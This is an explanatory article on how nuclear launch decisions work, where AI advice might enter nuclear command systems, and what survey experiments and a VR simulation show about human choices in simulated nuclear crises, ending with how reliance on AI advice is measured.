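# Simulated nuclear crises and the study of how AI advice affects human judgement

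## How nuclear launch decisions are made and where AI advice could enter

A simulated nuclear crisis is an invented emergency in which participants decide what a state should do with its nuclear weapons. Governments have run such exercises for decades to train staff and test plans. Researchers now also run them as experiments, and in some, participants get help from an AI adviser. An AI adviser is a decision support system, which is software that gives a human an assessment, forecast or recommendation but does not itself act. Researchers present the adviser as AI whether its outputs come from a real model or a script. They use these experiments to test whether the advice changes people's decisions and whether people follow it when it is wrong.

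Simulated nuclear crises imitate the setting of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, procedures, sensors and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders. Some estimates put the American version at more than 200 separate ground, space and airborne systems, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology. Much of NC3 is secret, so public accounts rely on doctrine, official testimony and a fair amount of inference.

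### From the first sensor to the order

Suppose that relations between Russia and NATO have collapsed, Russian mobile missiles have left their bases, and American satellites detect heat that might come from missile launches. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) follows a similar scenario through the American system. An intercontinental attack may leave as little as 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and missiles from submarines or nearby territory may leave only a few. Hays does not break down those minutes by stage, but all the stages share them, so the longer officers spend checking a signal, the less time the president has.

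**Detection.** Satellites are likely to give the first sign of a launch. Their infrared sensors pick up the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and ground radars look for the missile itself. Much of this has been automated for half a century. By the 1970s, American warning satellites used software to tell missile plumes from background heat. A reading that passes a preset threshold, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic path, automatically generates an alert. As a safeguard, the United States requires detection by at least two different and independent sensor systems for an alert, according to Saltini and colleagues.

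Checking two sensor systems guards against false alarms mainly because their faults are independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that each system shows a false launch on one day in a thousand. If their faults are unrelated, both will do so on the same day about once in a million days. If a single program processes both streams before anyone sees them, a fault in that program can corrupt both at once, and the odds of a shared false alarm move back towards one in a thousand. Hays therefore wants any software that merges sensor data to preserve the separate confirmations.

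Machine learning could help filter out false alarms at this stage. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to judge whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Agahi also describes two proposals, one to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles and another to monitor sensor readings for signs of broken equipment.

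Missile detections go to command centres for assessment, chiefly to the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon. Software there already merges the raw feeds, computes each missile's path, likely target and time to impact, and checks the tracks against intelligence databases. Officers verify the output, but they have so little time that the software does most of the calculations.

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was inviting bids for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", which would combine video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the system should display results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The call for bids covers space and missile threats in general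 and does not describe a fielded nuclear system.

A missile launch may not be part of an attack. Agahi thinks AI may detect launches well but still lack the political and military context needed to judge the threat. Saltini and colleagues foresee tools that detect changes in an adversary's behaviour and run through possible threat scenarios, which comes close to forecasting intent. There is no public evidence that such tools are used for nuclear purposes.

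**The emergency conferences.** If the warning holds up, officers convene a series of secure calls. In the first calls, known as threat conferences, they assess the sensor data. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, a missile attack conference links the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. Participants follow a script so that they pass on essential facts quickly and record decisions accurately. Command centres already have software that lays out options and their consequences, and planning tools that let commanders test hypothetical scenarios. A system that recommends one course of action over another would go further. Saltini and colleagues expect such a system, but they infer this from Strategic Command's stated priorities and hints in official documents.

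In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide carries the "football", a briefcase with war plans and secure communications. The president proves his identity with codes on a card, the "biscuit", and chooses from a library of prepared strikes or from options that planners have adapted to the crisis. He can also wait. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would retaliate on confirmed warning, after the first detonations, or once the whole attack has landed. Advice on whether a warning is genuine matters most if he is considering retaliation on warning alone, because no explosion has yet confirmed the attack. AI has also been proposed for generating and ranking strike options as new intelligence arrives.

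The command center and Strategic Command turn the president's choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code sent by radio, satellite and the very-low-frequency links that reach submerged submarines. Software can already compose these messages once a human has decided. Crews check the message against sealed codes, two people must act together, and electronic locks on most warheads open only with the right authorisation. Nobody can disable an intercontinental missile after it has launched. AI might help to detect a forged order or a tampered lock. Hays points out, however, that the designers of those locks meant them to slow the process down, and software tuned for speed could erode that delay.

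Other nuclear states make launch decisions differently and disclose less about them. Russia, like the United States, has an old and very large command network under a single decision-maker. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which monitored for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and, if the link to the leadership failed, passed launch authority to the lower-level official operating it (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, 2026). China has a simpler system with no Cold War hardware to retrofit, so it can adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan leave nuclear decisions to collective bodies led by their prime ministers. An AI system would therefore advise one leader in the United States or Russia, but something more like a committee in India or Pakistan.

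### How much AI is there already

Experts differ on how far AI has entered nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) reported that experts at a workshop broadly agreed that AI was already in parts of these systems, mainly early warning and signals processing. By September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described integration as under way and safeguards as lagging behind.

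Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as AI. Pattern-recognition software has sorted missile plumes from clutter since the 1970s, and people differ on whether to call it AI. Filtering a radar signal is also very different from advising a president. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is entering NC3, and they cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with American nuclear laboratories. That work is weak evidence, because researchers can test a language model (an AI system trained on text that produces text) on laboratory tasks without connecting it to a warning system.

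The closest thing to a current assessment of the Pentagon is *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026). In June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" there, apart from work such as NC3 cybersecurity, while the department concentrated on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. AI could still influence nuclear decisions indirectly, because most NC3 systems also serve conventional missions and conventional intelligence contributes to what nuclear decision-makers see. Shanahan considers indirect integration through such neighbouring systems almost certain, and he warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information in front of them.

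### What governments have promised

Official policy focuses on the launch decision. In a 2022 working paper at the United Nations, France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed to keeping human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, although the paper did not mention AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a presidential order requires positive human action. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that a human would stay "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing the president's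 decision.

The latest step came in September 2026, when President Trump received Xi in Washington. In its account of the meeting, China affirmed that AI must stay under human control. The United States, in its own account, announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that these arrangements include no means of enforcement or verification.

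The key terms are also loosely defined. A human "in the loop" usually must approve an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" watches and can intervene. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that states have not made clear what they mean by either phrase, or by "meaningful human control". American officers do not always use the terms the same way. Cotton promised a human in the loop, whereas the Air Force and Space Force officials in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* spoke of humans "in or at least on" it. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants Washington and Beijing to agree on a definition, so that they cannot use the same language to justify different degrees of autonomy.

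Better definitions would still leave a gap. A president who keeps every power described above might see a screen showing an attack at 96 per cent confidence and three ranked responses, with immediate retaliation at the top. If he has four minutes to decide and picks the top option, a human has made the decision and every public commitment has held. But the score and ranking may have effectively determined his choice, and he may have had no way to check either. The 2022 wording and Cotton's pledge come closer to addressing this problem than the Biden–Xi sentence does, because they cover informing the decision as well as making it. However, "involvement" in informing a decision could mean an analyst who examines the data or one who forwards an alert.

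Shanahan returned to this point at a meeting in Washington on 11 September 2026. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he argued that the most serious risks may come less from giving AI authority over weapons than from AI speeding up decisions and shaping what commanders believe to be true.

### The case for AI support and the case against

Supporters of AI point out that satellites and radars produce more data than analysts can work through in a crisis, so analysts may miss signs of an attack, or signs that an apparent attack is nothing. Software that merges sources and picks out connections could catch these signs. Machines could also check people and equipment. For example, a program that recognises a failing sensor might stop a false alarm before it reaches a general. Technical failures have caused several such alarms. Cotton argued that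 AI will "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while remaining subordinate to people. Hays adds that if AI, properly designed and operated, made warning data clearer and available earlier, leaders would have more time to confer, and more of them could take part.

Opponents, and many who are only wary, doubt that a crisis would work out that way. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, but he expects the dangers of faster nuclear timelines and less human involvement to outweigh the gains. An error in one model can spread through connected systems, and an adversary can poison training data or feed in false signals. He considers language models too brittle, biased and opaque for intelligence analysis that bears on nuclear decisions. He made that judgement in September 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since, but greater capability alone doesn't make a system's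 reasoning easier to inspect in a few minutes. The workshop experts were most concerned about outputs that are meant to support a rapid decision but that no human could validate in time. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study of non-nuclear command systems, also warns that heavy reliance on automated tools may erode the professional judgement people need to challenge them.

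Agahi warns about AI assessments that nobody has adequately verified, citing the American strike of 28 February 2026 on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. But the United States has not disclosed whether AI played any part in that strike, as Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* notes. The American commander has confirmed that the campaign used AI tools to process data, cutting some work from hours to seconds.

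Hardly anyone in this debate wants a machine to order a launch. The disagreement is about two predictions. The first is whether institutions would use the minutes AI saves for deliberation, or whether planners would come to count on the faster pace. The second is whether a leader or officer under pressure would notice when the machine is wrong and act on the doubt. Experiments can test the second prediction, which is psychological, but can do little to settle the first.

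### Petrov's false alarm

Nearly everyone cites the case of 26 September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, indicated that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer in the Serpukhov-15 bunker, and protocol required him to report the alert. He declined to report it as a confirmed strike because he reasoned that a real American first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches. Thirty years later, Petrov told the BBC, "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," and said that he had had all the data to suggest an attack was in progress and that nobody would have objected had he passed it up the chain.

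Arab News credits Petrov with preventing a mistaken retaliatory strike. That may be so, but his role was to assess warnings, he had no authority to launch anything, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done with a confirmed report. He compared the satellite's warning with what a sensible American attack would look like, which the system had no information about. He had not found a fault in the satellite. If Washington had chosen to open with a small strike, the same reasoning would have led him to the wrong conclusion.

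The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* uses the episode to argue against AI, on the grounds that today's systems are faster than Petrov's console, more confident in their outputs and more opaque, and leave a person like him less time to hesitate. It also claims that all nine nuclear states are building and deploying such systems, which goes well beyond what Shanahan or SIPRI could establish. Experimenters can use the episode as a template for scenarios in which a machine indicates an attack, the person has some reason to doubt it, time is short, and the alarm is false. They can then test Petrov's remark about luck by measuring what share of people in his position would do the same.

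### Why researchers simulate, and with what tools

People can fail this test by relying on automated advice too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, for instance by following wrong advice against visible evidence. Shanahan expects it to be worst under stress, ambiguity and lack of time. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault of rejecting automated advice that one would do better to follow, as when an officer dismisses a correct warning because he distrusts computers. The standard between the two is calibrated reliance, which means following advice to the degree that its accuracy in the situation justifies. Petrov's choice shows neither fault, but we can't tell from a single case how common they are.

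Historical cases are not a better sample, because no leader is publicly known to have decided on nuclear use with advice from modern AI. Records of real alerts are sparse and often secret, and researchers cannot test a serving president with a false warning. Even a full account of a real case would not show what the same person would have done without AI advice. That comparison matters because people also choose badly in simulated nuclear crises when no AI is advising them.

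Experiments supply the missing comparison by including a control condition, a group or round without the feature being tested. In an invented example, 200 officers read about the same incoming missiles, and half of them, chosen at random, also see an AI assessment that the attack is real. If 60 of the 100 officers with the assessment recommend retaliation, compared with 45 of the 100 without it, the best estimate is that the advice raised the figure by 15 percentage points. Choosing at random makes the two groups alike, apart from chance, in everything except the advice.

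A survey experiment uses a questionnaire to give participants randomly assigned versions of a scenario. It is cheap and can reach people who rarely take part in laboratory studies. Schwartz and Horowitz, for example, gave members of the British parliament and the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on any NATO country that helps Estonia. They studied automated launch as a threat, not AI advice. The method's weakness is that respondents only read about a crisis and choose an answer, with no colleagues to argue with and nothing at stake.

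An experimental wargame comes closer to a crisis in those respects. Players may take roles, argue and deal with the consequences of earlier moves. The game is simplified and repeatable, and researchers vary one feature between plays, such as the presence of an AI adviser, to estimate its effect. Because a whole group produces a single outcome, researchers need many plays before they can conclude much from a difference between conditions. Shanahan calls exercises, wargames and tabletop simulations "crucial, yet insufficient", arguing that no current model or simulation captures the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis.

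## How people choose in simulated nuclear crises without AI

To measure the effect of an AI adviser, researchers need a control condition that shows how people choose in a nuclear crisis without AI advice. Those unaided choices also limit what an experiment can detect. If nine in ten people strike without advice, an adviser can raise that share by at most ten percentage points, and researchers could miss an influence that would be obvious in a calmer scenario.

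Evidence on nuclear decisions made without an AI adviser is scarcer than one might expect. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, searched two large databases in early 2024 for research since the Cold War on how people respond to nuclear weapons. They judged 256 of 18,505 articles suitable, and found only some evidence that these scattered, one-off studies were becoming a coherent field. Two lines of work come close to a launch decision: survey experiments about a war with Iran and a virtual reality simulation of a Russian attack.

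### The Iran scenario

Much of the survey work is based on a scenario that Scott Sagan of Stanford and Benjamin Valentino of Dartmouth published in 2017. In it, the United States imposes sanctions on Iran for violating a nuclear agreement, and Iran responds with an attack. A ground war follows, which the United States expects to win but lose some 20,000 soldiers in the process. Its leaders consider dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end the war sooner. Sagan and Valentino modelled the dilemma on President Truman's choice in 1945 between bombing Japanese cities and invading Japan.

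About 56 per cent of respondents who read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians favoured the strike, compared with about 48 per cent of those who read that it would kill 2 million. In both groups, about 59 per cent would have supported a president who ordered the strike, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*.

Twenty thousand deaths would be a very heavy loss by the standards of recent American wars, so these answers don't show how people would choose if fewer lives were at stake. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) varied the number of deaths in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and his co-author Daniel Post used to train nuclear strike advisers at Strategic Command. In September and October 2024, the team surveyed 2,957 American adults through Prolific,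 a platform that pays people to answer questionnaires. They asked Prolific for equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans.

Depending on the version, respondents read that continuing the ground war would lead to 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000 American deaths. Another version gave no number and mentioned only political tension and public opposition to the war. In each version, about half the respondents read that the nuclear strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and the rest read that it would kill 2 million. The strike would prevent any further American deaths. Respondents then chose between the strike and the ground war.

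When the article gave no figure for American deaths, 13.8 per cent chose the smaller strike and 14.8 per cent the larger one. With an expected loss of 100 soldiers, support for either strike rose above 20 per cent. At 40,000 soldiers, half the respondents chose the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 35.9 per cent chose the one that would kill 2 million. The researchers added the version without a figure about five weeks after the others, so comparisons with it are a little less reliable.

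Even at 40,000 expected deaths, support was lower than Sagan and Valentino had found at 20,000. The two teams surveyed different people in different years, so this does not prove that Americans have become more reluctant. Opinion may also have moved since 2024, because the United States has now fought a real war with Iran. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) treat that war as a reason for urgent concern about the president's power to launch nuclear weapons. Like Slovic, the political scientist Rose McDermott co-wrote the survey study, so two of its authors are also advocates on the question they study.

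### Why twenty times the deaths changed so little

The larger strike would kill twenty times as many civilians as the smaller one, yet support for the two hardly differed until expected American losses reached 8,000. Slovic and his co-authors attribute this mainly to psychic numbing, the weakening of people's emotional response as the number of victims grows. Slovic and Lin illustrate it in *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* with a remark by Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life for one suffering man but added, "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million."

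Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, represents the same pattern with a curve that relates the size of a loss to how bad it feels. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, so each additional death adds less to the felt loss than the one before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the felt loss equals the square root of the number of deaths. Then 100,000 deaths produce a felt loss of about 316, and 2 million produce one of about 1,414. Multiplying the number of deaths by twenty therefore multiplies the felt loss by only about four and a half.

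A flattening curve also implies that saving the last lives at risk feels more valuable than saving the same number out of a larger total. On the square-root curve, saving 8,000 soldiers removes 89 units when it cuts losses from 8,000 to zero, but only 32 when it cuts them from 20,000 to 12,000. The researchers tested this with 484 of their respondents, who read that the strike would reduce American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000. As the theory predicts, they supported the strike less than those who read that it would reduce deaths from 8,000 to zero. Another explanation is that respondents may simply have thought that a bomb that left 12,000 soldiers to die was a poor way to end a war.

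Numbing probably explains only part of why the civilian toll mattered so little. About 70 per cent of all choices were for the ground war, and many who chose it rejected nuclear weapons or the killing of civilians on principle. People who hold that view will refuse both strikes, however strongly they feel the difference between the two. At the other extreme, some respondents wanted to punish Iran and denied that it had any innocent civilians.

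Other respondents compared the number of American deaths with the number of foreign deaths. One wrote that "100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans is ok", but that 2 million was not. Forty thousand is 40 per cent of 100,000 but only 2 per cent of 2 million. Such comparisons would explain why support for the two strikes began to differ only once American losses became a noticeable fraction of the smaller civilian toll.

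### Adding a second strike

Later in the questionnaire, respondents learned that the military had suggested a revised plan with two possible targets in the city. A strike on one would kill 100,000 civilians, and a strike on the other would kill 2 million. Everyone then chose one of the two strikes or the ground war.

| Strike offered in the first question | Chose it at first | Chose the smaller strike later | Chose the larger strike later | Chose either strike later |
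|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 28.2% | 4.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 34.9% | 5.1% | 40.0% |

Among people who had first considered the larger strike, total support for using nuclear weapons rose by more than 12 percentage points. Of these, 169 switched from the ground war to the smaller strike, which on the published counts was close to one in five of those who had refused the larger strike. Another 259 switched from the larger strike to the smaller one. One respondent, who disliked their own reasoning, described the smaller strike as "kind of like a bargain".

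Scientific American called this a decoy effect while the study was still under review. A decoy is an inferior option that makes a similar but better one look more attractive. A cinema that sells a large popcorn for $8 might add a medium at $7.50. Few people will buy the medium, but it makes the large look like good value. The published article does not apply the term to the 12-point rise, because the added option was the less destructive strike and a decoy has to be the worse option.

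The group first offered the smaller strike provides the proper test of a decoy effect, because the option added for them was plainly worse. Support for the smaller strike did not rise in this group. Thirty-nine people switched to it from the ground war, but 36 switched from it to the ground war, and 45 moved to the larger strike, which would kill 2 million people. Some who switched to the ground war wrote that, on reflection, they did not want civilians on any side to die.

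The paper attributes the 12-point rise to comparative evaluation, meaning that people find it hard to judge 100,000 deaths in isolation, but the number looks much better next to 2 million. Stable preferences can explain part of the rise. Someone who has always thought 2 million deaths too many and 100,000 tolerable will choose the ground war in the first question and the smaller strike in the second. The table suggests how common such people are, because 31.6 per cent chose the smaller strike when it was the only one on offer. Stable preferences alone would therefore have raised support from 27.6 per cent to about 32 per cent.

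It actually reached 40 per cent. By then both groups had the same three options and differed only in which strike they had considered first, so the remaining gap of about eight points looks like an effect of order. People who had just weighed 2 million deaths seem to have found 100,000 easier to accept. With some 1,200 people in each group, chance is unlikely to have produced a gap that size. The wording may also have contributed. For people who had started with the larger strike, the military's "revised" plan was an improvement on the old one, and they may have seen it as a concession.

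The respondents' explanations fit the comparison account. People who rated it important that killing 100,000 is "somehow better" than killing 2 million were, on average, 46 percentage points more likely to choose the smaller strike. But they gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have been justifying a decision they had reached for other reasons.

### Punitive attitudes

Respondents also differed sharply from one another. The researchers asked them eight questions unrelated to the war and gave one point for each punitive answer. Some questions were directly about punishment, such as whether the respondent favoured the death penalty for murder, believed in Hell, or thought some people deserve to suffer. Others were about abortion, gun ownership, the southern border and Confederate monuments.

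People with five or more points were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as people with one or none. More than 40 per cent of these high scorers would have used the bomb to save 100 soldiers, but no more than 20 per cent would have used it when the article gave no figure for American deaths. Their attitudes apparently made a difference mainly when the scenario included soldiers they could save.

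Among Republicans, 43.5 per cent chose the smaller strike, compared with 20.6 per cent of Democrats. Among people with high punitiveness scores, the shares were almost equal, at 46.9 and 46.7 per cent. The researchers conclude that the partisan gap mostly reflects punitiveness. However, their index makes it hard to separate punitiveness from party, because it covers guns, abortion and the border, which are among the issues that divide the parties. About 68 per cent of Republicans had high scores, compared with 8 per cent of Democrats, so comparing people with equal scores partly means comparing people with the same politics. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so the scores predict choices but do not show what caused them.

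Women were more likely than men to choose a strike in every version that gave a number of American deaths, and less likely in the version that gave no number. The researchers take this as a sign that women were more concerned about protecting the troops. The reversal shows that a group's average choice may not hold when the description of the crisis changes.

These differences complicate any experiment on AI advice. If, by chance, the group with the adviser in a small study has a few more punitive people than the other group, researchers could mistake their choices for an effect of the advice. Random assignment evens out such differences only when the groups are large.

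### The Nuclear Biscuit

Respondents to the Iran surveys could take their time, and their country would win the war whatever they chose. A president who has just heard that missiles are on their way has neither advantage. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, built a virtual reality simulation of that situation. They named it The Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the president's codes, and based it on research that included interviews with former officials.

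In *15 minutes to save the world*, the journalist Borger (2021) described his own session. His headset placed him behind the president's desk in the Oval Office, where a muted television showed a report on Russian troop movements. A siren went off, and a military officer took him by hidden lift to an underground situation room. A voice told him that sensors had detected 299 missiles launched from Russia. It said there was high confidence that they were heading for the United States, most likely for its missile silos in the north-west, and that an estimated 2 million Americans would die. Meanwhile, a Secret Service officer was telling him about the helicopters coming to evacuate him, and the siren kept sounding until he remembered that he could order someone to turn it off.

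A general from Strategic Command then appeared on a screen and pointed out a digital clock on the table. The clock counts down from 15 minutes, as *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D’Agostino, 2022) also reports. It had reached 12 minutes and 44 seconds when Borger learned what it was for. The general warned him that the country would lose all its land-based missiles if he made no decision before the clock reached zero.

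The officer opened the "football" and laid three sheets of paper on the desk:

- a limited strike on Russian missile silos and the main submarine and bomber bases, which would kill 5 to 15 million people
- a full-scale strike on Russia's nuclear forces, which would kill 10 to 25 million
- a strike that also hit the Russian leadership and the industries that sustain its war effort, which would kill 30 to 45 million

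None of the sheets included an option not to launch. Participants could question their aides, and the scenario gave them some reason to doubt the warning. When Borger asked whether hackers might have faked it, the aides replied that nobody could be sure, and his national security adviser recalled a recent briefing about an attempted cyber attack on the early-warning network. Another aide asked how he would face the country if he failed to respond. Borger rejected all three sheets and ordered a strike on Russia's remaining weapons, to be launched only after the first missiles had landed and the attack was certain. The simulation ended as the officer displayed the launch codes.

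Weiner and Kütt collected their data in autumn 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. CISAC's *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (2024), the announcement of a talk by Weiner at Stanford, describes the work as "an experiment and two controlled observations" but does not specify what the experiment varied. The launch rate is therefore best read as a description of what people did in this scenario, not as an estimate of how much the clock, the siren or the general's warning influenced their choices.

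The launch rate is uncertain. According to press reports, about 90 per cent of the 79 participants chose to strike back. Neither number appears on the project's own page, which promised results for 2024, or in the public description of the data. Kütt told Borger in December 2021 that the great majority of participants so far had picked one of the three sheets and very few had decided not to respond. But the notes to a later podcast with Weiner, Riles's *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, put the share who launch at two-thirds.

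The figures may refer to different groups, since Weiner and Kütt also demonstrated the simulation to officials, congressional staff and journalists. They may also use different definitions. Borger's decision, for example, counts as striking back but not as launching before the clock ran out. Until the researchers publish a full count, one can safely report only that a clear majority launched. If 79 is right, the sample is also small, and even two equal groups would have about 40 people each, enough to detect only large differences.

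Weiner and Kütt (2025) have deposited transcripts of what participants did and of the interviews afterwards in a data archive under the title *Nuclear Biscuit*, with release set for December 2025. The archive's entry lists no publication based on them. Weiner has said that participants reported wishing they knew more or feeling that something was unclear, but also feeling pressure to decide anyway. She suspects that some picked an option just to get the experience over with. According to Riles's notes, Weiner also found that people fell back on familiar institutional language and prioritized protecting military assets over human survival.

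The researchers conclude that their results cast doubt on the assumption that a president would weigh costs and benefits rationally. The interviews support that conclusion better than the launch rate does, because a person could retaliate after careful thought or refuse out of panic. The scenario also pushes participants towards launching, with a general who warns of disaster and an aide who appeals to their duty. That pressure belongs in the simulation if a real conference would go that way, but it makes the result depend heavily on the script. Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, helped design the simulation and paid for part of it. It is also unclear how closely stress in a headset resembles stress in the real situation room.

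There is almost no record of real presidents to compare with the results of simulated crises. On 6 October 1977, Jimmy Carter joined a secret conference call to rehearse the response to a surprise nuclear attack. It was the first such drill to involve a president. Documents published in the National Security Archive's *Ivory Item* (2024) suggest he may have authorised a simulated retaliatory launch. Weiner and Kütt's team found no evidence that any other president had taken part in a realistic drill.

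### Leaving out "do not launch"

A president can always decline to launch, whether or not anyone mentions that option. Weiner suspected that a president might not think of it in a crisis, and tested the idea in a survey experiment. Some respondents saw only strike options with different death tolls, while others also saw an option not to launch. More people declined to launch when that option was listed. According to Weiner, the additional refusals came from people who would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest casualties.

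Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente give a similar account of the research in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*: many people choose "no launch" when it is shown as an option, and most choose some form of retaliation when it isn't. They list a manuscript on such sets of options by Weiner, Slovic, Kütt and two others, but neither they nor Scientific American give percentages, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

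Weiner infers that people who wanted to refuse lacked the presence of mind to ask for an option nobody had shown them. Some may instead have assumed that refusing was not allowed, since people who answer questionnaires usually pick from the options listed. A president is freer to refuse, as Borger was when he set aside all three sheets. Most participants in the simulation still picked a sheet, which makes Weiner's reading more plausible.

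### What this implies for AI advisers

An AI system that selects, orders or words the options could change what people choose without recommending anything. This is an inference, because none of these researchers gave participants an AI-generated list, and nobody in the surveys believed that a computer had chosen the options. But each of the three steps has a parallel in their results. Adding a less destructive strike raised support for nuclear use, and adding an explicit refusal lowered it. The order in which people saw the two strikes appears to have made a difference of about eight percentage points. As for wording, support was lowest when the article emphasised political opposition to the war and left out the number of soldiers at risk.

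Other surveys have also found that wording affects responses. Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022) summarises an experiment by Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells on a representative sample of Americans. Vivid information about the consequences of a nuclear attack made respondents less willing to support one, as did an explicit risk of nuclear retaliation.

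Suppose two programs brief a president on the same war. One reports the number of soldiers likely to die, and the other reports falling public support for the fighting. Both reports are accurate, and neither recommends a strike. If leaders respond as the survey participants did, the first briefing will lead to more nuclear strikes than the second. A test for automation bias that looks only at whether people follow wrong advice would miss this effect.

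Human advisers can already influence a leader through the options they present. Military staff decide which strikes go into the nuclear football, and Slovic and his co-authors warn that advisers could manipulate a leader this way, "consciously or not". To learn what AI adds, researchers would have to compare its list of options with one written by staff officers. A leader might accept the AI's list more readily than the officers', or might distrust it more, and the surveys don't show which is more likely.

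The influence could also encourage restraint. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente want "do not launch" and "pause and verify" to appear on the same page and in the same format as the strike options. Software could present them this way every time, and describe the expected deaths in terms that people can grasp, if the people who wrote its specifications required it to.

An experiment on AI advice needs a control group that sees the same options, in the same order and wording, without the advice. If the group with AI advice sees two strike options and a recommendation while the control group sees only one strike option, any difference between their choices could come from the extra option rather than the advice.

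## How reliance on AI advice is measured

Even with a control group, researchers have to decide what counts as relying on advice. An officer who agrees with an AI adviser may have followed its advice or reached the same view alone. Psychologists distinguish these cases with the judge-adviser design, in which the participant gives a first answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. The change between the two answers shows how much the advice mattered.

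The design is older than modern AI. Researchers developed it to study advice from other people, and studies with an AI adviser surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people relied on AI appropriately. Twenty of them asked participants for a first judgement before showing them the advice, and 20 tested lay people. Most of this research uses civilian tasks such as classifying diseases or solving puzzles, so effect sizes may well differ for officers in a nuclear crisis.

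### Weight of advice

When the judgement is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In an invented example, an officer first puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent. The AI adviser's estimate is 67 per cent, and she revises hers to 45. She has moved 25 of the 47 points between her first estimate and the adviser's, so the weight is about 0.53. The weight would be zero if she had ignored the advice and one if she had adopted it completely.

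*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes some problems with the formula. If the officer's first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, even though the agreement may have made her much more confident. When the gap is small, a trivial change can produce an extreme score, so someone who goes from 60 to 64 after hearing 62 gets a weight of 2. Someone who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight. Scores below zero or above one are rare, perhaps under 5 per cent of cases according to *Advice Taking When the Stakes Are High* (2025), and researchers often change them to zero or one, whichever is nearer.

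Another version of the formula uses absolute distances, which keeps every score between zero and one but loses the direction of the change. Suppose the officer distrusts the AI and responds to its estimate of 67 per cent by lowering her own from 20 to 10. The standard formula gives −0.21, but this version gives 0.15, as though she had moved slightly towards the advice.

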